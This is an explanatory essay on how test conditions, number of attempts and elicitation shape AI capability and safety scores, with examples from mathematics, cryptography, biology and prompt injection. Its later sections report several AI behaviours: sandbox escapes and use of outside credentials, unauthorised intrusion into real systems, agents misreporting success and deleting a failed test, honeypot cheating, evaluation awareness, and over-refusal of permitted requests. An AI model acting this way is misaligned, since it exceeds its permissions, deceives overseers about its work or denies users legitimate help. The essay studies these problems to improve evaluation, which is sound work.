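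According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, because of poor quality or violations of the project's conventions. Suppose they rejected half of the passing work at every task length. An agent that passed every test would then have only 50% of its work accepted, so it would have no 80% horizon if scored by acceptance instead of tests. The rejection rate probably varies with the length and type of task, so this is only an illustration.

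Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

METR has begun to test such work itself. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly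 below the bar" a year earlier.

The commentator Ramez Naam (2026) tried to quantify the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing METR-style 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived them from the models' scores on Epoch's index, not from METR measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

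Some real assignments may also be impossible, for instance because the data they need do not exist, and this would lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1 on possible tasks, but 15% of its assignments at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all assignments, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 1 hour to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 2 hours 48 minutes. Impossible tasks could account for part of Naam's gap, but a factor of 33 would need other causes as well, such as missing context and stricter standards for what counts as finished.

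## When one success is enough: mathematics, code-breaking and dangerous capabilities

Every failure hurts a company that lets an agent change its customers' bookings, but a mathematician looking for a proof needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail first. In work like the mathematician's, the peak score describes normal use, provided that someone can recognise a success.

Suppose a model solves a particular problem on 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $50. A user with a perfect verifier will need 50 attempts on average and spend about $2,500. The model's pass@100 is 87%, and $2,500 may be a very good price for the answer, even though a pass@1 of 2% makes the model look almost useless.

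This works only if the verifier is extremely reliable, especially when right answers are rare. If about 2% of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones, about a third of the answers it accepts will be wrong. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, about five out of six will be.

### OpenAI's 372 problems

Mathematics has one of the best verifiers available in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check each step. OpenAI used Lean for part of the largest release of AI mathematics so far, on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the release as 722 papers by an internal model on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects.

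Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

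The 372 solved problems are enough to show that the model can do research mathematics. Leech and colleagues count among them 90 from a list of 500 that AI models ranked as the most important in the subject. A specialist who has waited years for one of those answers doesn't need to know how many other problems the model failed to solve.

Someone with a new problem needs to know how often the model succeeds. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues give the share of the 372 problems that OpenAI lists as fully solved and the share it lists as solved in special cases. The other figures can be calculated from these.

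| Outcome | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
| No published result | about 3,630 | 90.7% |

So a mathematician who sends the model a problem like the ones on OpenAI's list has perhaps a 6% chance of getting a full solution. OpenAI chose the list, and the rate for a different set of problems could be much higher or lower.

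Counting the failed attempts also raises the cost of each result. If they used as much computing as the successful ones, each published result took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or between $1,100 and $11,000. That is still cheap for an answer to an open research problem, but almost 11 times the average that OpenAI announced.

The model was given about one prompt per problem, so the 9.3% is closer to a pass@1 than to a pass@k, even though the release looks like a case of picking the best of many attempts. More attempts at each problem might raise the figure a great deal or hardly at all. If the model had a 9.3% chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve 62% of them. If it can solve the same 372 every time and none of the others, ten attempts would still solve 9.3%.

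"One prompt" is also an imprecise measure of effort, because in three hours a model can try and abandon many approaches before it returns a paper. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, asks whether the model wrote each proof in one go or worked back and forth with the proof checker Lean. If it used Lean, a single prompt could cover a long search with built-in verification. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so his complaint about the procedure is fair. But his statement that "we know nothing about the failure rate" is wrong, since the number of attempted problems gives a good idea of it.

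At least one major result was produced under different conditions from the rest. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a strip where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it needed far more than three hours of computing. That doesn't make the proof less useful, but a reader who assumes the most famous result took the average computing time will overestimate what three hours of computing can achieve.

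### Successes without a denominator

OpenAI disclosed less in an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), which presents "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. The programmer Simon Willison observed at the time that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Willison (2026) gives the cost as less than $2,000 per problem. At $2,000 per problem, each solution would have cost $2,000 if the model had tried only those ten, but $200,000 if it had tried 1,000.

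It is unclear whether the $2,000 covers each problem or all ten. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the total tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly that much. The figure also excludes the time of the people who, according to the same passage, prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

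Readers can calculate a success rate from the October figures, but comparing it with other rates is hard. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The lower rate could reflect a worse model, or a harder or less carefully chosen list of problems. A company that moves on to harder problems as its models improve should expect its success rate to fall.

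A fixed list of problems avoids this difficulty. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes its collection of open problems as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI mathematics, a stable set for tracking later results. Mathematicians also help Epoch sort the problems into tiers of significance, so that ten minor solutions do not look like ten major ones. Another approach is to let outsiders choose the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that experts had set in their own fields. The number of attempted problems was therefore public from the start. However, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

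### What Lean does and does not check

Lean largely removes that difficulty for the papers that use it. About 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. A single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

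Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is a very low rate, but the way they happened matters when counting successes. The papers are not all independent successes, because those that build on one another can fail together. For example, the release's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other papers in the release.

When Lean accepts a proof, the main remaining task is to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, because a sound proof may establish something easier. Xena gives an example of a mismatch in two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as coded is false. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any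 attempt to prove it. A pass is strong evidence that the formal statement is true, but not a guarantee. Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, and it could have others that an AI model might exploit.

That happened openly in part of the October release. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered more, and Xena suspects OpenAI published before some of the formal versions were complete. The share of main results that a computer has checked is therefore lower than the "45% with Lean code".

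How hard it is to compare the two statements depends on the subject. The one about the zeta function takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which experts have checked. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had read them all carefully, but considers the proof's success by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right.

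A formal check can also take a lot of work and computing power. An OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane, with a written proof of 18 pages. Epoch AI reports that the formal version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The effort behind a success therefore includes both finding the proof and checking it, and for some proofs the checking may take more. So many papers could come with code because models now do much of this formal work.

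### One weakness in HAWK

One success is also enough in code-breaking. If anyone finds a serious weakness in a cryptographic scheme, the scheme is no longer safe to adopt, even if a thousand earlier attempts found nothing. An attack is often easy to verify. For instance, the scheme's own check shows whether a forged signature works.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

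These conditions are far from those of everyday use. The work cost almost $1,700 an hour, and the researcher kept giving the model direction. Willison quotes a prompt from Anthropic's cryptography work in which the researcher reminded the model that "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". A subscriber who asked only once would probably have got much less.

A standards body has to know what a well-funded attacker could do, and such an attacker could easily afford $100,000 and one expert. An average subscriber's result would make the scheme look safer than it is.

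The conditions are still worth reporting beside the result. They show that a small company or a criminal group, as well as a government, could have carried out the attack, and that the model and a skilled person achieved it together. It would also help the designer of another scheme to know how many schemes were tested in the same way and were not broken.

### Why risk tests aim for the highest score

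AI developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A single success in such a test shows that the model has the ability. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation.

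Poor elicitation can hide much of what a model can do. Changing the harness nearly doubled Devstral-2's score on programming tasks and nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If those had been tests for dangerous abilities, a tester using the worse harness might have declared the model safe. On a leaderboard, the same mistake only lowers the model's ranking by a few places.

Repeating the test cannot settle the matter either, because a determined attacker may try many more times than the tester did. Suppose the attacker has 100 attempts and can recognise success. To keep the attacker's overall chance below 5%, the model's success rate on each attempt must be below about 0.05%. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs around 5,800 failures in a row. At these thresholds, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, however many the attacker makes.

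Few testers can do that for a long task. Instead, they usually try to make each attempt as strong as possible, and then allow for what they may have missed. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took this approach. Testers had to assume that attackers might get round a model's safeguards or steal the model, and so had to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. They also had to consider the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

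The policy required testers to leave a margin for later improvements by forecasting how far additional training and better elicitation might raise the results before the next full round of tests. A new round was due when effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of elicitation improvements had accumulated.

Such a margin is necessary because outsiders keep getting better performance from models after release, as Poetiq did with its harness for Gemini 3 Pro. Its size is much harder to determine, because nobody can measure the effect of a harness that does not exist yet, and past gains have varied widely between models and tasks.

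A company also has a commercial incentive to look for the best harness and the right number of attempts when it wants a high score on a programming benchmark, but to stop looking early when a high score would mean adding costly safeguards to its model. A low score on a dangerous-capability test therefore needs a fuller account of its conditions than a high one, including how much time and money the testers spent on elicitation.

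One objection to relying on peak scores is that they can exaggerate the danger. A model that answers hard written questions about laboratory work when experts write the prompts may be of little help to a beginner doing that work. If developers restrict models because of such scores, they may withhold useful help from students and researchers for a small gain in safety. They can find out how much a model helps by testing beginners on laboratory tasks with and without it.

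### What novices achieved in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial they ran with 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together model a procedure for constructing viruses. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

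| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if AI had no effect. Neither P-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the trial found no statistically significant effect on the main outcome or on any single task.

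The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. The first row represents 4 completions among 77 people with AI and 5 among 76 without. With so few completions, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut the completion rate by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

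The other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They did this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

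Even the upper end of that range is much less than a reader might expect from models that do very well on written biology tests. Part of the reason may be that a novice has no answer key. If a model gives ten different explanations for a failed experiment and one is right, a tester with the key can count a success at pass@10. The novice has to choose one, spend days testing it in the laboratory and, if the experiment fails again, work out whether the advice or their own technique was at fault. A peak score also doesn't measure whether a beginner will think to ask the right question.

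The trial also has limits. Its participants were beginners, so it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same models, just as an average subscriber's results would have provided little evidence about HAWK. It also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones were already in use when the results appeared in February 2026. A developer can finish a peak test before releasing a model, whereas a laboratory trial takes months. The decision about safeguards for the newest models therefore usually has to be based on the peak score, with older trials as a guide to how much of that ability a beginner can use.

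## Safety scores and the conditions of the test

Half-hearted testing makes a model look safer than it is, both in tests for dangerous abilities and in tests that measure safety directly. A safety score usually measures how rarely something went wrong, so a tester can get a good one by attacking the model weakly or giving it little chance to misbehave. An inflated safety score can do more harm than an inflated capability score, which may disappoint a buyer. It can lead a company to release a model too early, or a customer to trust an agent with private email.

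Some safety scores measure resistance, or how well a model withstands people who try to use it for harm. Others measure conduct, or what the model does unprompted while working on a harmless task. As Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

### How many tries an attacker gets

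An attacker who fails can usually try again. The chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds is the attacker's pass@k, and it depends on how the model's failures are spread across cases. Suppose 1% of attacks on a model succeed. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If the model instead always fails in the same 1% of cases and never in the others, the attacker's chance stays at 1% regardless of the number of attempts.

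Real models fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The first row of this table shows those results, and the other two rows are calculated from the single-attempt rate.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
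|---|---|---|---|
| Measured attack success | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| If attempts were independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| If the same cases always failed | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Up to ten attempts, the attacker does nearly as well as it would if the attempts were independent. After that, progress slows, probably because the model is much harder to fool in the remaining cases. The 63% can't be calculated from the 4.7% alone. The formula for independent attempts overestimates it by 36 points, and treating 4.7% as the whole risk underestimates it by 58.

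Newer models resist attacks far better, but the number of attempts still matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model, reports how often attacks succeeded after 1 and 15 attempts. The test used 1,130 attacks that competitors had devised against leading models in 28 scenarios.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
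| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The two Claude models are only 0.3 points apart after a single attempt, a gap a reader might ignore, but 3.5 points apart after 15. A single attempt succeeds against GPT-5.6 Sol more often than 15 attempts do against Opus 5.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that one instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read a page whose hidden instruction works 0.2% of the time, about 20 will obey it.

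Few developers publish enough data for such calculations. In a June 2026 comparison, the technology news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported attack success for Opus 4.8 at several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test that used known attacks, and Google had published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

### Which attacks, and where

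An agent's environment can affect how often attacks succeed even more than the number of attempts does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

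Anthropic could therefore have truthfully announced either 0% or 78.6% for the same model. A company has some reason to rely on the 0% if it uses the model only for programming in a similar environment, but not if it lets the model click through websites and office software.

A perfect score on a small test can also hide a modest failure rate. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on attackers succeeding in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, that result would rule out only failure rates above 2.3%, with 95% confidence. The article also reports attackers' 2.0% success rate in 15 attempts on the broader test, so readers could see that prompt injection had not been solved everywhere.

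Attackers, however, look for whatever works on the model they are attacking rather than drawing from a random sample. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may handle familiar attacks well and still fail against new ones. The 1,130 competition attacks are a fixed collection. Anthropic picked ones that had worked on several models, which makes the test harder, but nobody had adapted them to Opus 5. For that reason, Anthropic also tests its models against attackers who adjust to each model's responses.

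Test conditions also differed between companies. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. That should have helped the other companies' models, so it does not explain Anthropic's lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, was at a disadvantage because some of the attacks had been developed against it, and Anthropic says its results are not directly comparable.

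### Refusing harmful requests

Repeated attempts also matter when a user simply asks for something harmful. Anthropic gave Opus 5, working as a programming agent, 61 malicious requests ten times each, and the model refused 89% of the time. A user who made each request ten times would succeed at least once with 11% to 69% of them, depending on how the model's failures to refuse are spread across the requests. Anthropic's ten runs per request are enough to narrow that range, but its table gives only the average.

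A model could score 100% by refusing everything, so Anthropic also measures how often the model helps with permitted requests on sensitive subjects, such as testing a website for weaknesses.

| Model | Refused malicious requests | Helped with permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |

Sonnet 5 looks safer in the first column, but it failed to help with about one permitted request in twelve. Some of its extra refusals may come from general caution rather than better judgement about which requests are harmful.

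Conversation length is another condition. Opus 5 gave a harmless response to all 300 harmful requests about elections when each was sent in a single message. Anthropic then ran 120 longer conversations in which a simulated user began mildly and asked for more at each step, and Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of them. The scenarios and scoring differ, so the nine-point difference can't be attributed to length alone, but a user who saw only the 100% would expect too much of Opus 5 in longer conversations.

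Test conditions can also be harsher than everyday ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models tested and the highest rate of helping with permitted security tasks. Anthropic ran the test without the additional safeguards it applies in its products. The refusal rate therefore describes only the model, and a filter might still stop a customer's harmful request. Refusal rates with and without the safeguards are both useful, because filters can fail and a company may change them without changing the model.

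### Conduct in a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In a test it reported in November 2026, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often its models used files or credentials (such as passwords) from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Claude Mythos 5 in 39%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

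Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, notes that the improvement comes from controlled tests. The escape rates are closer to how often a model uses a gap in the sandbox when it has one. Someone who reads only the headline might mistake them for how often these models break out during ordinary jobs.

The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often a gap exists. If one job in 1,000 had a gap like those in the test, and the models behaved the same way there, Mythos 5.2 would use outside files or credentials in 31 of every million jobs, and Mythos 5 in 390. Gaps do occur by accident. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

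Anthropic had to weaken the sandbox for the test to work. In a secure sandbox, all three models would have scored near zero whatever their inclinations, much as a white patch switched off the projector feature that RTINGS wanted to measure. The gaps made the conditions less realistic on average but far better at revealing a difference between the models.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to be chance, even if Anthropic ran only 100 scenarios per model. The 0.2-point difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 means very little, because even with 1,000 scenarios per model it would have a standard error of about 0.8 points.

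It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5.2 has become more trustworthy or better at recognizing tests. A sandbox with easily accessible passwords may look staged, and a model that identifies it as a likely test may leave the passwords alone for that reason.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a UK AI Security Institute test described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already listed among its limitations that evaluation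 awareness might be more common than the company believed.

A model can say that a situation looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway. How often it suspects a test in real use also matters, because a model that suspects one in almost every task, real or not, cannot easily behave well only in tests.

An OpenAI experiment partly supports this reply. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a difference, and the rate moved substantially in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A model's guess about what a test measures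 may therefore affect its behavior more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

The same researchers found that all six models they studied did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was for. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a safety score too low as well as too high, so a tester cannot correct for it just by subtracting a few points.

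Evidence from Anthropic's newest model suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a honeypot, a test that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice added one line to the start of the prompt that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Share of runs in which the model cheated | Without the line | With the line |
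|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2.

The post describes these findings as very tentative, and the table covers one line in one environment. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Part of its better record on honeypots may therefore come from recognising them.

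Researchers can also test how evaluation awareness affects behaviour by weakening the signals inside a model that correspond to it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this increased misaligned behaviour. Similar steering in another model made it say less often that it suspected a test, but had little effect on misconduct. The effect seems to vary between models, so results from a model's predecessor are weak evidence about how the model itself will behave.

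In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

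These figures show that awareness often plays a part, but cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of its effect on behaviour. Suppose an audit found misconduct in 1% of transcripts. If awareness had prevented none, the rate without awareness would also be 1%. If it had prevented misconduct in every one of the 43%, the rate would be 44%. The true figure is probably much nearer 1%, since awareness can shape a choice without preventing anything bad, but the 43% does not show how near.

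The sandbox result is uncertain for the same reason. Opus 5.5 reached almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, with less evidence in the audits that it was aware of being tested, which suggests that suspicion of a test does not fully explain the improvement. A more direct check would be to run the sandbox scenarios with and without a hint that they are a test, as peralice did with the honeypot. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. That judgement is based on much more than one test, so doubt about the 3.1% does not overturn it.

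### Training on cases like the test

A developer can also improve a safety score without making the model much safer in general. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model directly on cases like those in a test. Its score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits did not.

Other training carried over better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is a different task from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

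Two models can therefore have equally good scores on one test and behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI's training of o3-preview on public ARC-AGI puzzles raised a similar doubt about its puzzle score, but ARC Prize could test it on private puzzles. Safety testers need an equivalent, such as an audit whose scenarios don't resemble the training cases. Without one, a near-zero rate of misconduct may only show that the model has learned how to behave in that test.

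### Rare failures at large scale

Even a fair test can be too small to reveal a failure that will happen every day in heavy use. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. At the same rate, a service with ten million runs a day would have about 1,000 failures a day.

Anthropic found behaviour about this rare when it monitored Opus 5 inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic says the model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

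An incident rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per completion or per job. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one job. If a job takes 200 completions and incidents are independent, a rate of 0.01% per completion means that about 2% of jobs will have at least one incident. If most incidents cluster in a few difficult jobs, that share is much lower.

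*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study conducted with the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions of real programming work. In about 2% of sessions, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and a similar share contained severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

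Zhang's 2% and Anthropic's 0.01% cover different models and behaviours and use different units, so they do not contradict each other. But a reader who saw the figures without their units would think one set of agents behaved 200 times worse than the other.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how much the denominator can change a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

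Anthropic found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three and one more, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, mainly because the larger search included a vast number of runs in which such an incident was far less likely. The first rate is much more relevant to someone planning a similar cybersecurity test, and even that may be too low, since the 141,000 transcripts include evaluations by other partners.

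A rate also depends on how well the search works. Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first scan because it had overlooked a set of transcripts that also had internet access. In the larger search, a first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. Any incident that left no such signs could have escaped the count.

These cases also complicate the idea that a model behaves best when it thinks it is being tested. Claude had been told that nothing it did could reach a real system, yet it intruded into real organisations' systems. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts in its released products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same.

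Developers can find some rare failures before release by making tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, together with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Researchers take past conversations, remove identifying details and let the new model respond in place of the old one. The model has fewer clues that it is in a test, and the mix of requests is close to what users really ask. Even so, a simulation with 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

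## Launch announcements and the rules on disclosure

Most people see capability and safety scores together, in the table that a company publishes when it launches a model. In the launch tables of autumn 2026, the scores in a model's column often came from several set-ups, and sometimes from two versions of the model with different safeguards. Readers may naturally take such a column to describe one product.

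### What OpenAI's footnotes add

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September 2026, has 40 rows of scores and 17 footnotes. A line below the tables explains that every score is the maximum at any reasoning effort. The footnotes and main text add conditions for particular rows, including these:

| Benchmark | Astra's score in the table | Conditions given elsewhere on the page |
|---|---|---|
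| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | 99.9% | OpenAI's own harness |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (programming) | 53.3% | Extra instructions on writing clean code |
| SRE-Bench (analysing compiled software) | 88.0% | One attempt; 99.2% within four |
| ExploitBench (attacking known software flaws) | 100% | No production safeguards |
| ExploitGym (attacking known software flaws) | 42.4% | No production safeguards, no six-hour limit |
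| Computer-use safety (lower is better) | 2.4% | Generic harness without the usual protections |

No single set-up produced all of these scores, and the effort level probably varied too. In ARC Prize's tests, the 99.9% came from high effort, and maximum effort gave 98.6%. OpenAI does not list the effort level behind each of the other scores, so a customer cannot tell which setting to use to get them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists Astra's default effort as medium but reports its score at maximum effort.

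Other companies' models can also perform better below their highest setting. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 because the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, came at high effort, not maximum effort.

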